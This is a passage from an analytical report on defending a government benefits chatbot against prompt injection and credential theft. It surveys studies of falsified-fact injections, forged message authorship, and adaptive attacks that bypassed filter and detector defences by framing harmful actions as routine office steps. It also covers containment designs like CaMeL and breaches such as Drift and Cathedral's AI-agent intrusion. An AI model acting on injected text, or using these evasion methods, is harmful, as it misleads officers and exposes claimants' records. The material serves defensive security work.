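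Fixed rules caught the obvious successes, and a single AI judge checked for subtler ones. The researchers compared two candidate judges with human ratings of 300 results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They kept the one that scored 0.75; the other scored 0.29. The chosen judge agreed with people less often on falsified requirements, and it tended to flag falsified summaries where there were none.

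### Commands and false facts

The guardrail cut misrouting from 38% to 2% but left falsified summaries at 8%. Cisneros-González and colleagues suggest this is because the two attacks look different. To misroute a file, an attacker generally has to write an instruction, which is out of place in a housing application. But to falsify a summary, they can put a lower income in an attachment, and the model then reports that figure instead of the one on the official form. The defences in the test marked or screened outside text, but none checked where a value in the summary had come from.

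Most of the successful cases the researchers read through involved replacing the real number with a plausible false one. Attacks that openly told the model to change the record usually failed, or the summary mentioned the discrepancy. This fits the table, where falsified summaries and requirements made up 14 of the 95 attacks that succeeded without defences and 12 of the 14 that succeeded against the combined defence.

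The researchers are right to still call this a hypothesis. They counted only 30 falsified summaries in 500 attempts, and the judge probably overcounted. With eight successes in a hundred trials, the test might not have detected a defence that halved the rate.

A larger test, *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), has since found the same pattern in other settings. It used 90 simulated cases in which assistants do office work, maintain software or settle disputes between buyers and sellers. In one, the platform's record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence. Whether the buyer demands the larger sum or writes that it is the authorised total, the assistant carries on with its normal job and refunds too much.

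Across five models, 17.0% of attacks succeeded with no defence. With software that detects and removes injected text, only 2.4% of attacks that gave the model a new goal succeeded, but 12.1% of attacks that misstated the facts still did. The gap remained after the researchers reworded the attacks to be harder to detect. Restricting which tools the assistant could call hardly helped, because issuing a refund was part of the task. These cases are also simulated, and the attacks fit the task closely, so they are stronger than most attacks an agency would receive. But the two teams used different tasks, models and defences, which makes the hypothesis considerably more believable.

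Zhang and colleagues also define an attack in a way that suits government work. Text is an attack when it is meant to settle something its author has no authority to settle. An employer has authority to say what it paid the claimant, but not to say that the agency has already checked her savings. If the employer lies about the wages, that is ordinary fraud, and the agency needs other evidence to catch it whether or not it uses an assistant.

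Attackers can also forge a message's author. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe an email whose body imitates the layout the software uses to separate messages. The email program treats it as one message, but the model reads it as two, the second apparently from somebody the user trusts. The imitation does not have to be exact, because a model goes by resemblance, whereas a database would reject an imperfect copy. On one common data format, the attack worked in 31% to 43% of attempts across six models. Defences that stopped more than 99% of injected instructions let through up to half of the forged data.

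At the benefits agency, an employer could write a comment that imitates a line of the official record. Even a perfect barrier between instructions and data would not help, because a forged record is data. This strengthens the case for keeping such comments out of the assistant's reach altogether.

### The most frequent attacks were not the most harmful

Cisneros-González and colleagues also had the judge score the harm each successful attack could do, from 0 for none to 4 for fraud or the exposure of internal controls. Misrouting worked most often, in 20.2% of attempts across all conditions, but its average harm score was 1.0. Fraudulent payment details worked in 11.4% of attempts and averaged 4.0. Leaked rules also averaged 4.0. Proposals to give aid to ineligible applicants worked in only 1.0% of attempts but averaged 3.0. An agency that looked only at success rates would fix misrouting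 first, even though the other three attacks could do more harm when they worked.

Much of this ranking follows from the scale itself, which defines payment fraud and leaked rules as level 4 and an erroneous routing as level 1. The researchers are surely right that counting successful attacks is not enough, but another agency might rank the harms differently. A misrouted application for emergency aid could leave someone without money for food. Applicants would be unlikely to misroute their own applications, but a hostile landlord who writes the supporting letter might do it. Leaked rules seem less serious in this design because the assistant's output goes to an officer, and the rules would reach the attacker only if someone then copied them into a letter.

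### What an officer's review can catch

In the municipal design, an officer makes every decision, and attackers try to change what that officer sees. Whether review works depends on the attack. An officer can spot a false income if the official figure appears next to the summary, but has to read the file to discover that the summary leaves something out. New payment details stand out if the screen also shows the old ones. If the assistant has archived the application as a duplicate, an officer may never see it.

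Courts trust this kind of review heavily. A technical note from the courts of Minas Gerais, CIJMG (2026), calls the judge's conduct the most effective barrier, as long as human control is uninterrupted. The Parauapebas case supports that view, since the court found the hidden command while going through the file. But an officer with 60 small applications to clear in a day may not read as closely as a judge deciding an 842,500-real claim.

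Research on how far officials defer to software is mixed. Cisneros-González and colleagues cite studies from several fields in which people relied too much on automated advice, especially when the advice was hard to check or they were overloaded. They also cite experiments with public employees that do not support assuming everyone defers. Their own test included no officers, so its harm scores describe what could happen if an officer acted on the manipulated output.

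A document can contain hidden text that the model reads but an officer who opens the file cannot see. A review screen therefore needs to show the text that the software extracted and highlight anything invisible on the page.

Officers also cannot rely on the assistant to warn them. Zhang and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted an attack that gave it a new goal, it pointed out the manipulation 69.2% of the time. GLM-5 did so 37.5% of the time. Both models did so least often when the attack they resisted misstated facts or what those facts meant. An officer who gets used to warnings about planted commands may take their absence as a sign that the figures are right.

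Ordinary software could do some of the checking. Cisneros-González and colleagues propose comparing every figure in the summary with the official fields and rejecting any that conflict, though they have not tested this. If officers spent five minutes reopening each of the 10,000 applications a month, the work would take 833 hours, or about six full-time officers. If the software flagged one application in 30, checking only those would take about 28 hours.

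The comparison works only where the agency has its own figure. The agency can check an income against the form or the tax record, but a doctor's letter may be the only evidence that a claimant cannot work. The officer has to read that letter in full, because the software has nothing to compare it with.

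## Choosing defences against prompt injection

An officer's review can catch some manipulated output, but claimants read the benefits assistant's replies without anyone checking them first, so its defences against prompt injection have to work without a person. Resistance defences, such as training, marking untrusted text and guardrails, try to make the model or a filter around it harder to fool. Containment defences assume that hostile text will sometimes fool the model and limit what can happen afterwards. An agency can combine the two, but the evidence for each is different, because tests measure resistance as a percentage, while the case for containment is an argument about which actions the software allows.

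### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers usually test defences against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

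Two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, guard against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. The other 10 guard against prompt injection.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | How they work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Mark trusted text off from untrusted text, repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, or add protective wording | Above 95% |
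| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% for PIGuard, about 90% or more for the others |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a hidden test that an injection should disturb | Every case for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

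All the attacks repeated the same loop: propose hostile text, run it against the defended system, score the result, then keep and revise the most promising versions. In the search attack, a language model wrote the new versions. It was given the target's responses to earlier versions and a score from 1 to 10 that another model had assigned to each. It had up to 800 tries per scenario but rarely needed that many. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, half of the successful searches took 13 tries or fewer. Adding Spotlighting raised that figure to 14.

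A second method used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model towards attacks that scored well, and gave it the defence's published description. More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in each. An automated test that finds no weakness is therefore only limited evidence that a defence is secure.

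MELON illustrates how attackers can adapt to a defence. It runs the assistant twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the retrieved text. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call must have come from the text rather than the user, so MELON flags it. Without using any knowledge of how MELON worked, the search attack got past it 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when an attacker who knew how it worked wrote instructions that applied only if the task was not summarising.

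Much of the successful text presented the harmful action as a routine step required before the user's task, such as logging a request or confirming an address, without any instruction to ignore the model's existing instructions. A filter strict enough to catch that would also catch a lot of ordinary office writing, and the usefulness scores support this. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of tasks with no defence and 39% with PIGuard, the filter that was hardest to bypass. It completed 72% with PromptGuard, but attacks succeeded 94% of the time.

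These percentages may not apply directly to a government service. The researchers tested different defences in different ways, so the figures can't be used to rank them. The search attack also had access to each filter's confidence score, which an outsider would not. An employer who plants text in a claim gets one try and may never learn what happened. But a fraudster could open a claim of their own, act as both claimant and employer, and practise until something worked.

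Defences also did better on a stronger model. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted all of the benchmark's stock attacks, but the search attack succeeded against it 75% of the time with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as part of a larger defence, because filters stop unsophisticated attackers, as the simple guardrail did in the municipal experiment.

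### How well newer models resist

Those models date from 2025. Laboratories have since trained newer ones against automated attackers and published the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* covers the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, and an earlier VentureBeat article covers the February card for Opus 4.6. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) summarised the June card for Claude Fable 5. The figures for OpenAI's models come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

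Two tests come from sources other than a single laboratory's card. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition, and *INFUSE* (2026) is a benchmark of attacks on AI agents.

| Model and setting | Attacker's attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| The same | Up to 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
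| Claude Opus 4.6, constrained coding tasks | 200 | 0% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browsing | Rate per attempt, in 129 environments | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct injection | Rate per attempt, automated attacker | About 0.05% |
| Three versions of GPT-5.6, indirect injection | Rate per attempt | 2.94% to 3.77% |
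| 13 models, public competition | More than 271,000 in total, by 464 people | 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt |
| Models in *INFUSE*, without added defences | Rate per run | 19.6% on average |

The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate per attempt. If every attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 86% of the time. The measured rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have resisted nearly every attempt while others failed quickly. The 0% success rate for constrained coding also suggests that the risk depends heavily on the task, so a buyer should ask for results on tasks like its own.

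The 57.1% for Opus 4.6 is the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds, while the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds in a different setting. The two figures therefore don't measure progress between the models. The gap between 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them is more informative, because it shows the effect of the safeguards. An agency that runs the same model without them should expect results closer to 31.5%.

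Indirect injection succeeded about 75 times as often as direct injection against GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the difference may be due to training. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, wrote the direct attacks, and *GPT-Red* (2026) implies that OpenAI also used it to train GPT-5.6. A model will probably do better against an attacker it was trained against. TechRepublic notes that the success rates describe OpenAI's test environments and do not estimate the chance of a breach in a live service. For the benefits agency, the figures are another reason to worry more about employers' comments than about what claimants type.

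The public competition had a stricter definition of success than most tests, because an attack had to cause a harmful action and also hide it from the user. However, the attackers could see the whole conversation. If the attempts were spread evenly over the 13 models, about 100 attacks succeeded against even the most resistant one. Attacks that beat the most resistant models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, so an attacker can develop a method against a strong model and reuse it on a weaker one. Resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability, so buying the most capable model is not enough protection. Gray Swan, a security company that runs this kind of contest, held six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026 with support from British and American government institutes, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

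An attack success rate can also be low because the test was cut short. In *INFUSE*, attackers appeared to compromise Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 3.2% of runs, but the runs had hit a spending limit and stopped early. Blocking a fixed list of attacks is also weak evidence that a defence works. AI4I (2026) studied jailbreaks and found that fixed templates worked at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all the confirmed successes came from an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal, usually within one or two rewrites.

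Small models, which an agency might run on its own servers, deserve particular caution. In *CapLite* (2026), repeating the user's request after the untrusted text still let through 13% of attacks (969 of 7,432). Figures for large models go out of date within months, so an agency needs results for the exact version it intends to use. Anthropic, for example, has already replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.2, whose card Mowshowitz reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

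### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current language models, so they ask what a more limited agent can do safely. Their rule is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this rule and apply them to ten invented applications. They justify the designs by reasoning alone and ran no attacks against them.

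The strictest design lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. If a claimant asked about a payment, the benefits assistant would recognise the question and the software would open the claimant's payment page. A hostile comment in the claim could not reach the model, but the assistant would also be unable to explain anything in the claim.

A looser design lets the model read results after it has committed to a list of tool calls. For the claimant's question, it would plan to search the guidance and read her claim. A comment telling it to send a message could not make it do so, because sending is not in the plan, but the comment could still distort the reply. If the plan does include an email, hostile text can change its contents.

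Casework assistants that read many documents can isolate each one by having a separate copy of the model, without tools, read it and return only a yes or no, a number or a category. Hostile text in a landlord's letter can then only produce a false answer about that letter, which the landlord could also do by lying in it. Willison proposed a more general version with two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees outside text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes the quarantined model's results along as named placeholders, so the privileged model can use a result without reading it. In another design, the planning model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives.

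The remaining design defends against hostile text in the user's own message. Software uses the user's question to fetch the relevant information, then deletes the question before the model drafts a reply. This would weaken the attack in which a link fills in the chat message, but the reply could no longer respond to how she worded her question.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also explain why a filter that admits only on-topic questions is weak. An attacker can put a question about benefits and a hostile request into the same message, and the filter accepts or rejects the whole message. A calendar interface that withholds event descriptions gives their booking assistant more protection. The benefits agency's trimmed claim applies the same idea.

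Measured results for containment are scarcer, but *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) reports some for coding agents. Its system, CapScope, checks each action against permissions that fit the task. The researchers planted instructions in a project file that coding agents read for guidance. The agent carried out the attack in 3 of 15 runs with CapScope, compared with 11 of 15 under the strongest alternative. The test was small, but containment evidently reduces harm only as far as the permissions are tight.

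### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

In Willison's two-model design, hostile text cannot add a step to the plan, but it can change the values a step uses, such as the address on an email. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) closes this gap by labelling every value with where it came from and who may see it. Ordinary code checks these labels before each tool call, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes.

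Suppose the benefits agency decides to let its assistant read employers' comments after all, and to let it email explanations to claimants. A claimant asks it to email her the reason her payment fell. Her employer's comment contains a hidden instruction to send her file to an outside address.

1. The planning model receives her question and descriptions of the tools, but nothing from her claim. It writes a short program that fetches her last two payments and the comment, extracts the reason for the change, and emails an explanation to the address on file.
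2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It calls the claims API with her access token and labels what comes back. The payments carry the agency's label, and the comment carries the employer's.
3. The interpreter passes the comment to the quarantined model and asks for the reason. The hidden instruction may fool this model completely, but the model has no tools and can only return some text. The interpreter stores that text under the employer's label.
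4. The program reaches the line that sends the email. The interpreter first runs the agency's policy for that tool, a short function written by programmers. The policy requires that the address came from the agency's own records and that the recipient may see everything in the message. Both are true, so the email goes to the claimant.

The program doesn't send anything elsewhere, so the instruction to forward her file has no effect. If she had asked the assistant to send a copy to the address given in the comment, that address would carry the employer's label and the policy would block the email, whereas the two-model design without labels would have sent it.

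If the employer's comment falsely claims that she failed to report a second job, the email will still repeat it, because CaMeL tracks where a statement came from but does not check whether it is true. The labels help, since the software can use them to introduce the employer's words with "your employer told us". CaMeL also treats the claimant's own message as trusted, so a link that fills in her question could still change the plan. Her token would limit the damage to her own claim.

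CaMeL's main drawback is that it is inflexible. If a user uploads a letter and asks the assistant to do whatever it says, CaMeL cannot plan the steps, because they are in a document that the planner is not allowed to read. Nasr and colleagues note that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. They left CaMeL out of their tests because most of their chosen attacks could not have worked against a plan that was already fixed. Its absence from the list of broken defences therefore does not show that it survived an adaptive attack.

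CaMeL also slows the assistant down. *ToolFence* (2026) ran it on AgentDojo and found it significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, partly because a quarantined model has to process untrusted results before the program can use them. A claimant waiting in a chat window would notice the delay, but a casework assistant that prepares files overnight could tolerate it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the system to several agents working together, found that someone must also describe the format of each tool's output in advance, because the planner has to write code that handles the output before it has seen any. Without these descriptions, CaMeL completed too few tasks to be useful. The paper treats writing them as a modest one-off job, which it would be for an assistant with four tools. A department that connects dozens of old systems, few of them well documented,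 would have more to do.

Other work from 2026 changes the checks themselves. CaMeL applies its policies only when the program reaches a tool call, so it may block the third step of a plan after carrying out the first two. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way to state rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. *CapLite* is designed for small models and doesn't rely on the model to write any part of its own security, presumably because small models write such code badly. CaMeL may therefore be a poor fit for an agency that wants to keep everything on its own modest hardware.

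### CivicShield and the arithmetic of layers

A third option is to stack many defences and hope that one of them catches what the others miss. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, proposes seven layers for government chatbots. In order, they are:

1. permissions tied to each session
2. a filter for known attack patterns
3. a filter that compares the meaning of messages with that of known attacks
4. a risk score that builds up over the conversation
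5. a detector for unusual behaviour
6. a comparison between several models for risky questions
7. referral to a person

Patil simulated only layers 2 to 5, which flagged 72.9% of 716 attacks but blocked just 29.3%. The assistant would still process the remaining flagged attacks (43.6% of the total), under closer monitoring and with extra checks from layers that the simulation left out. The headline figure of 72.9% is therefore the share of attacks detected, including those that were not blocked.

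Results also depended on who wrote the attacks. The layers blocked all 70 of Patil's own simulated attacks that escalate gradually over many messages. On harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, they flagged 47% and blocked 2%. They had flagged 70% of Patil's imitations of such requests, and the paper presents the drop as evidence that home-made tests overstate how well a defence works. None of the attack categories involved hostile text in a document, so the simulation provides no evidence on indirect injection.

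The system wrongly blocks honest users in longer conversations more often than its overall rate suggests. Patil reports that it blocked 2.9% of 720 harmless cases, which meets the target of under 3%. But it blocked none of the 570 cases that were single messages. All 21 wrong blocks were among the 150 longer conversations about government services, a rate of 14%. Patil had deliberately put security-related wording into 40% of those conversations, so real claimants would probably be blocked less often. Still, people sort out complicated claims in longer conversations.

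Patil's paper estimates an attack's chance of getting past the whole system by multiplying its chances of getting past each defence. For a gradual attack, the paper assumes 30% for the meaning filter, 15% for the risk score, 20% for the behaviour detector and 5% for a human reviewer. This gives 0.045%, or one success in about 2,200 attempts.

That calculation is valid only if the layers miss attacks independently. Here, an attack that gets past one layer is more likely to get past the next, because the risk score takes part of its input from the meaning filter and the behaviour detector works largely from the same measurements of meaning. An attack worded like an ordinary office procedure could therefore get past all three for the same reason. If the 15% of attacks that get past the risk score also got past the other two layers, the three together would miss 15%, not the 0.9% that multiplication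 gives. The simulation suggests this overlap, since only 0.3% of the attacks were caught by the risk score alone and 0.1% by the behaviour detector alone.

The human reviewer is a further problem, because reviewers see only the conversations that the automated layers refer to them. An attack that none of those layers notices never reaches a person, so the 5% does not apply to it. For the benefits assistant's 1,000 attempts a month, Patil's multiplied figure implies about one success every two months. If the automated layers' failures overlap completely and the missed attacks are never referred, the same assumptions give 150 successes a month. The real number is probably somewhere in between, but nobody has measured it.

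Patil acknowledges that failures may be linked and recalculates with a correlation factor, getting 8.2% in the most pessimistic case. The paper's own formula gives about 4.3% for that case, so the published figure is more pessimistic than the formula supports. Both figures depend on a correlation factor that is a guess. Tests with adaptive attacks give better evidence, and Nasr and colleagues still got through several filters combined.

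Layered defences add the most protection when they fail for different reasons, as a filter and the claims API's permission check do. CivicShield's first layer is similar to that check because it limits which databases and APIs a session can use. It may be the most valuable part of the proposal, but Patil did not simulate it.

### What to choose for the benefits assistant

Containment is the better place to start, because most of it barely inconveniences claimants. The assistant already has a token for one claim and a version of that claim without strangers' comments. A fixed plan would also suit it, since nearly every question needs a search, a look at the claim, or both. CaMeL becomes worth its delay only if the agency brings back comments or outgoing messages. Once containment is in place, the agency can pick a model with good results under repeated attack and add a guardrail, tuned on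 real conversations so that it seldom blocks an honest claimant. A filter that blocked 1% of a million harmless messages a month would interrupt 10,000 of them.

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to resist | Most stock attacks and most single attempts | Some persistent attackers, and false facts | Little, apart from occasional refusals |
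| Marking untrusted text or repeating the request | Some stock attacks | Over 95% of adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro | None with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but marking caused many more errors in the municipal experiment |
| Guardrail | Crude attacks and commands that look out of place | Instructions that read like office procedure, and false facts | From almost none to nearly half of completed tasks |
| Fixed menu of actions | Any action outside the menu, and hostile text in records | A wrong choice from the menu | The assistant cannot explain a record or handle unforeseen requests |
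| Fixed plan | Extra tool calls | Altered contents or recipients within planned calls | Tasks fail if the next step depends on what a document contains |
| Isolated reader with strict answers | Spread from one document to the rest of the case | A false answer about that document | Details that do not fit the permitted answers disappear |
| CaMeL | Extra tool calls and forbidden movements of data | False facts in permitted messages, and hostile text in the user's own message | Slower replies, and some tasks become impossible |
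| CivicShield's four simulated layers | 29.3% of attacks blocked, and a further 43.6% flagged | 27.1% of attacks, with hostile documents untested | 14% of longer harmless conversations blocked in a demanding test |

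## Protecting passwords, keys and supplier connections

Defences against prompt injection do not stop an attacker who uses a stolen credential to query the claims API directly. The harm then depends on what the credential gives access to and how long it keeps working.

### What each credential opens

The benefits assistant relies on at least six kinds of credential, and suppliers hold some of them. In the table, we assume that the agency still needs a service account for its older claims system.

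| Credential | Where it usually sits | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| A claimant's login | Her phone, password manager or memory | Her claim, and perhaps other services that accept the same login |
| A caseworker's login | A work laptop | Every case the caseworker may open, and any stored chats with a staff assistant |
| The assistant's administrator account | The browsers of a few staff or a supplier's engineers | Control of the system prompt, tools and guardrail settings for every user |
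| The key to the model | The agency's server | Use of the model at the agency's expense |
| The service account for claims | The agency's server | Up to 2 million claims |
| Tokens that suppliers hold | The suppliers' own cloud accounts | Whatever the agency lets each supplier's product read or change |

Even if the administrator account gives no access to records, a thief could use it to add a line to the system prompt that makes the assistant tell claimants to confirm their bank details on a fake page. At 23 messages a minute, the altered prompt would affect about 1,400 replies an hour, all sent under the agency's name. Changes to the prompt or the list of tools therefore need a second person's approval, as changes to the agency's code would, and staff need a saved copy of the old version to restore.

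The key to the model is less useful to a thief, but they can still run up the agency's bill, use up its allowance so that claimants get no answers, or attack somebody else from the agency's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the model's supplier stores files or past conversations under the same account, the key may open those too.

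### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers copied data from many organisations using tokens that belonged to Drift, an AI chatbot for dealing with customers. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams. Customers typically connect Drift to Salesforce, a widely used system for storing customer records, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. They authorise the connection through OAuth, and Drift keeps the resulting tokens. Some are refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire, so that nobody has to sign in again. A thief with a refresh token may be able to renew access in the same way.

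The attackers started with Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where companies store their code. They had access between March and June 2025, according to a Salesloft statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The investigation found only limited reconnaissance of Salesloft's and Drift's applications during those months (The Hacker News, 2025). The attackers then got into Drift's account with Amazon's cloud service and took the tokens for customers' connections.

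CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft did not explain how the attackers entered the GitHub account or how they moved on to Amazon. *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), an analysis by the security company SpecterOps, offers an explanation for the move to Amazon. It says Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, which are the keys that automated jobs use to install software on Amazon's servers. Anyone who can set up a workflow can often make it use such keys. This explanation fits the workflows that Salesloft reported, but Salesloft's statement does not mention this step.

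Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), of Google's threat-intelligence team, found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers queried customers' Salesforce systems from 8 August until at least 18 August. They counted the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then copied large volumes of data, including users' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and up to 10,000 support cases per query.

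Google judged that the attackers mainly wanted more credentials. They searched the stolen data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are a sensible place to look because people paste credentials into them when something isn't working. The attackers deleted their query jobs, but the logs remained.

The attackers did not need to trick the Drift chatbot, so neither a guardrail nor CaMeL would have hindered them. The theft would also have worked if Drift had been an ordinary contact form.

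Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News, but only 22 companies had confirmed by September that the theft affected them. Most victims have little reason to disclose it. Google's advisory refers to "corporate" Salesforce systems and names no victims, so it is unclear from the advisory whether any were public bodies. A public body that had connected Drift to its records would have faced the same risk as a company.

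Salesloft said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift, SecurityWeek reported. Google said it did not stem from a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Both statements can be true, in which case customers had nothing to patch. SpecterOps argues that by approving the connection, customers made the security of their own records depend on Salesloft's cloud account. Most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved app.

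The damage was also wider than first reported. On 26 August, Google relayed Salesloft's view that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Two days later, Google reported that the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read a very small number of mailboxes. It told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Limited permissions did help, because the email tokens could open only mailboxes specifically connected to Drift, not others in the same organisation.

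Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft. They restored the connection between Salesloft and Salesforce on 7 September. An agency that relies on such a connection needs to be able to work without it for weeks.

### The key that still worked

Credentials can also leak without an attack. On 13 July 2025, Marko Elez published a script on GitHub that contained a private key for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Elez worked for the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that has since closed, and, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), had access to sensitive databases at several departments, including the Social Security Administration.

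GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for exposed keys, found this key. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys found that it gave access to at least 52 of xAI's models, including one that was four days old when Elez published the script. Caturegli emailed Elez, and the script soon disappeared from GitHub, but the key still worked. Deleting the code doesn't remove copies that people have already made, so the key's owner has to cancel it at the service that issued it.

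The key gave access to xAI's models, and nothing in the report suggests that it gave access to government records as well. Caturegli worried that someone who could not keep an API key private might be just as careless with government data. Another DOGE employee had earlier left an xAI key on GitHub for two months. That key exposed models built to work with internal data from Musk's companies. A key to a customised model like these can be more sensitive than a key to a public one.

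### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

Public bodies also depend on their suppliers' security. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded a few months earlier by former DOGE staff, including Elez, disclosed that it had broken into internal systems at Anthropic. It did so under Anthropic's bug bounty programme.

According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days to break into Anthropic and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through flaws in other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. Cathedral says the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

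Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said the intruders did not reach its source code, customers' conversations with Claude, or the model weights, the numbers that make a model work. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It switched off the affected services until their suppliers had confirmed repairs, and has seen no sign that anyone else used the flaws, according to Inc. Russia's summary of The Washington Post's report.

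The two companies agree on most of what happened but dispute how serious it was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

Each company had a commercial reason for its version. Cathedral sells AI security services to the US government and to companies, and Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) calls a frightening report its best brochure. Anthropic was preparing to go public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, gave the most useful outside opinion after reviewing the findings for The Washington Post. He thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better, but he also described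 connected third-party software as a huge problem for every company.

Anthropic's detection claim is compatible with Cathedral's account, because monitoring can flag an intruder on the same day but after the intruder has already read the salaries.

AI laboratories guard their models closely but run payroll and scheduling on the same software as ordinary companies, according to Infobae. Its examples include three researchers from Hacktron AI, who in July went from OpenAI's public developer forum to its internal code in under 72 hours, spending less than $3,000 on AI. A government department has much the same weakness when it pays for an expensive review of its new assistant but has not checked its helpdesk system since signing the contract.

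For a government customer, the exposed contact details may matter more than the salaries. Someone who knows which official manages the department's account can send that official a convincing phishing email. GOV.UK Chat's users are better protected, because even an intruder who got much further into Anthropic's systems would not have found their questions there.

### How AI speeds up the use of stolen credentials

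Attackers using AI models broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026 and took records on millions of people, according to research by the security company Gambit, which Live Science covered in *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Gambit told Claims Journal that the AI tools produced thousands of reports that included the internal systems to attack next and the credentials to use. Mexico's electoral institute and the state of Jalisco, both on Gambit's list of victims, deny that anyone breached their systems.

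Three attacks that Anthropic investigated also involved stolen credentials. In one, a criminal stole a single developer's token and had full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. In another, a group copied more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In the third, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage stole credentials for a remote-access device at a North African government's technology authority, took over the authority's central account server and stole more than 300,000 national identity records.

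Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, so three hours may not be typical, but it is a reasonable figure to plan for. An agency that reviews its access logs once a week would probably notice such a thief too late to stop the theft.

### Keeping keys out of prompts, code and tickets

The assistant's software attaches the key to each tool call, so the key never needs to be in the model's input. If a developer puts the key in the system prompt, the software sends it to the model's supplier with every message, and any user who gets the assistant to reveal its instructions also gets the key.

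Keys in code are harder to eliminate because developers add them for quick tests and forget to remove them. The usual remedy is a secrets manager, a service that stores keys centrally, releases each one only to the software that needs it, and records every release. Many cloud services can also identify a program by the machine it runs on and issue it a temporary credential, which leaves no permanent key to steal.

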